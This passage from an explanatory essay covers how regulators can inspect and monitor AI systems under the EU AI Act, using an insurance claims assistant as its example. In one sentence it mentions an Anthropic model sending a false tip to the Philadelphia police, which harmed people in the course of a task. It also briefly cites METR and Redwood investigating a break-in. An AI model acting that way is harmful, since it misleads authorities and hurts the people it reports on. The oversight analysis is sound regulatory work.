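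| The assistant got 470 right | Its answer to each claim, scored again | The scoring program counted some wrong payments as correct |
| The head of testing signed the report | An interview with that person | The head of testing never saw the log |

None of this shows whether the score still holds. To check, the inspector could draw 500 recent claims at random from the runtime logs, have experienced claims handlers decide them without seeing the assistant's decisions, and compare the results. If the assistant got 455 right, its score would be 91% instead of 94%. Even if its accuracy hadn't changed, its scores on two samples of this size would differ by at least three points about one time in 14, so the inspector couldn't conclude much. If it got only 425 right, or 85%, a drop that large would be very unlikely to occur by chance, though the recent claims might be harder than the test claims.

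Checking a report against commits, bills and answers takes far longer than reading it, perhaps several days for a single item. But a vendor that had invented a test would also have to invent all three to match.

The interview is worth the time because a signature doesn't show that anyone understood the document. In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to Purolea, a company that had used AI agents to write its specifications and procedures. A firm that drafts such documents with AI can still have a sound process if people who know the process correct the drafts and the staff then follow them. Otherwise, the documents may describe a process that the factory doesn't use. An inspector can check by watching one batch being made and comparing each step with the written procedure. For the insurance assistant, an inspector could do the same by sitting beside a reviewer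 for an afternoon.

### Tools for matching requirements with evidence

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) maps the Act's requirements to checks that an inspector could run, which the Act itself doesn't specify. It sorts the duties into 11 groups and breaks each group into smaller requirements with suggested checks. Every check is either a control, such as a review of procedures and safeguards, or a test of how the system behaves. Each check targets one or more of the data, the model, the organisation's processes and the final product.

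The balance between controls and tests varies a good deal. For technical robustness, five of the seven suggested checks are tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks. For human oversight, all seven checks are controls, including confirming that a person can take over from the system at any time and making sure that tamper-evident logs record its decisions.

An inspector who did only those seven checks could approve the insurer's review step without learning whether reviewers catch mistakes. To find out, the inspector could send 50 payments with a wrong account number through the review, with transfers disabled, and count how many the reviewers stop. Buscemi and colleagues don't present their list as exhaustive, so an inspector could add this test. Their mapping is also stricter than the law in places. For example, Article 12 requires logs, but it doesn't require them to be tamper-evident.

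A file is easier to compare with evidence if its writers had that use in mind. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides separate open-source templates for documenting data, models and applications under the Act. The people who know each part fill in its template, and the application document refers to the model and dataset documents instead of copying information that may later change. In the insurance case, the vendor would write the application document and refer to the developer's document on M.

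Inspectors benefit most when the vendor keeps every version of a document unchanged and writes a new one whenever the system changes. Someone investigating the €2,000 payment could then read the version in force on that Tuesday. If the vendor kept overwriting a single file, it would describe only the present system.

Lucaj and colleagues revised the templates after feedback from people at several companies, then filled them in for a dataset of skin tones, a model that finds human outlines in photographs, and a safety system for construction sites. These examples show that the templates work for quite different material. The vendor's link to the document on M is of little use, though, if M's developer won't share that document. A small vendor that wants the simplified treatment will have to use the Commission's form instead of these templates.

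### After a serious incident

The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines for reporting. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

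Many errors will never reach the regulator this way. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to harm such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of the law on fundamental rights. A €2,000 payment to a stranger probably wouldn't qualify, but refusing claims from one ethnic group far more often than similar claims from others might.

The deadlines also run from the day the firm becomes aware of the incident, so a firm that notices late can still meet them. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip its model had sent to the Philadelphia police, and another nine to tell them. If Article 73 had applied, only the nine days would have counted, and the report would have been on time.

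After reporting, the provider has to investigate. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must inform the authorities first. Suppose the vendor's engineers want to remove a line from the prompt to see whether the unfair refusals stop. They would have to tell the authorities before doing so, but the text doesn't require them to wait for permission. A careful vendor would also save the old prompt, settings and logs, so that somebody else could repeat the experiment on the original system.

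The rule covers investigations, but it is less clear whether it covers urgent repairs. Anthropic reversed several faulty changes within days of finding them in 2025, which was right for its customers. A provider can protect both its customers and the evidence by making a complete copy of the system before repairing it. But the duty applies to the provider of the high-risk system, which in the insurance case is the vendor. M's developer could therefore update its servers during the investigation without breaking Article 73, though its written agreement with the vendor might prevent this.

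The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. That may be enough time to restrict a dangerous product, but it is rarely enough to explain a complicated failure. METR and Redwood were still revising their view of the Hugging Face break-in on their sixth day at OpenAI.

### Continuous assessment

An inspection shows how a system worked at the time, and the next one may be years away. The European standards organisation ETSI has a technical specification for continuous assessment, TS 104 008, that is meant to shorten such gaps. Its main elements are triggers, measurements, thresholds and reports. An assessment of the €500 rule might go as follows.

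1. A trigger starts the assessment, for example a new release of the assistant or the end of the day.
2. Software measures the share of payments above €500 that have a matching approval.
3. It compares the result with a threshold, say 100%.
4. It writes a report, and a result below the threshold alerts the vendor and whoever oversees the assessment.

If an engineer switched off the approval step, the vendor would know by the next day, whereas an annual audit might not reveal this for months. The reports would also form a history that a regulator could read after an incident.

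The assessment would still depend heavily on the vendor, which would normally propose the measurements and thresholds. Even a 99% threshold would let 12 of the 1,200 large payments each month go out unreviewed without an alert. If only new releases triggered an assessment, a fault on the servers of M's developer would not trigger one. The software also reads logs that the vendor controls, so the assessor would need a separate feed of payments from the insurer's bank, which would still leave out vouchers.

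### Registers with missing entries

Regulators can inspect only the systems they know about, and registers that rely on self-reporting can be incomplete. New York State's inventory of government AI, for example, omitted several known programmes. Such a register can mislead readers even if every entry is accurate. If an agency's entry is blank, readers also can't tell whether the agency uses no AI, misunderstood the definition or never answered.

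To estimate how many systems a register is missing, an auditor needs a second list from another source, such as purchase records. Suppose the register has 150 systems and the purchase records list 20, of which 15 are in the register. If those 20 are typical, the register covers about 75% of all systems, and the true total is about 150 / 0.75 = 200. The real number is probably higher, because systems that staff built themselves with free tools would tend to be missing from both lists. New York City's department had a similar blind spot when it checked bias audits, because it started from a list of companies that had published an audit.

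The EU will have this problem with systems near the boundary of its high-risk category. A provider can conclude that a system whose use is listed in Annex III isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider has to document this conclusion and register the system in an EU database. In July, the EU removed two of the items required in these registrations to reduce paperwork. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning, but they first have to notice the system, and they won't find it in the database if the provider never registered it.

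### Trade secrets and security

Developers' usual reasons for limiting public access also apply to regulators. A competitor could learn a great deal about how a product works from a complete technical file, and training data may contain personal information. Security may be the strongest reason, because the Annex IV file describes the system's cybersecurity measures and a stolen copy would help an attacker. If authorities in many countries each held copies of files, datasets and source code, thieves would have many more places to steal them from.

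The Act's confidentiality rules partly address concerns about trade secrets. Authorities must protect the information they obtain, and the AI Office may use what it collects only to apply the Act. Because competitors don't see the file, trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding documentation from a regulator than for withholding it from the public. But the AI Office can appoint outside experts, and a developer could reasonably object to one who also advises a rival.

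Confidentiality doesn't stop theft, so where the inspection takes place matters too. The Act allows remote access to datasets through an interface, so an inspector can search the data without taking a copy. For weights and code, an inspector could work on the firm's own computers. Often an inspector needs less access than that. For example, an inspector can check whether the vendor's tested prompt is the one in use by comparing two hashes, as long as someone independent of the vendor takes them from the right machines.

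The conditions on source code and trained models protect firms from needless demands, but they also give an uncooperative firm ways to delay. It can supply thousands of pages of documents and argue that the inspector hasn't exhausted them. After six months of such arguments, the minimum retention period for the logs could have expired. The AI Office can keep the logs from being lost by ordering the firm to retain its data before requesting anything the firm is likely to contest.
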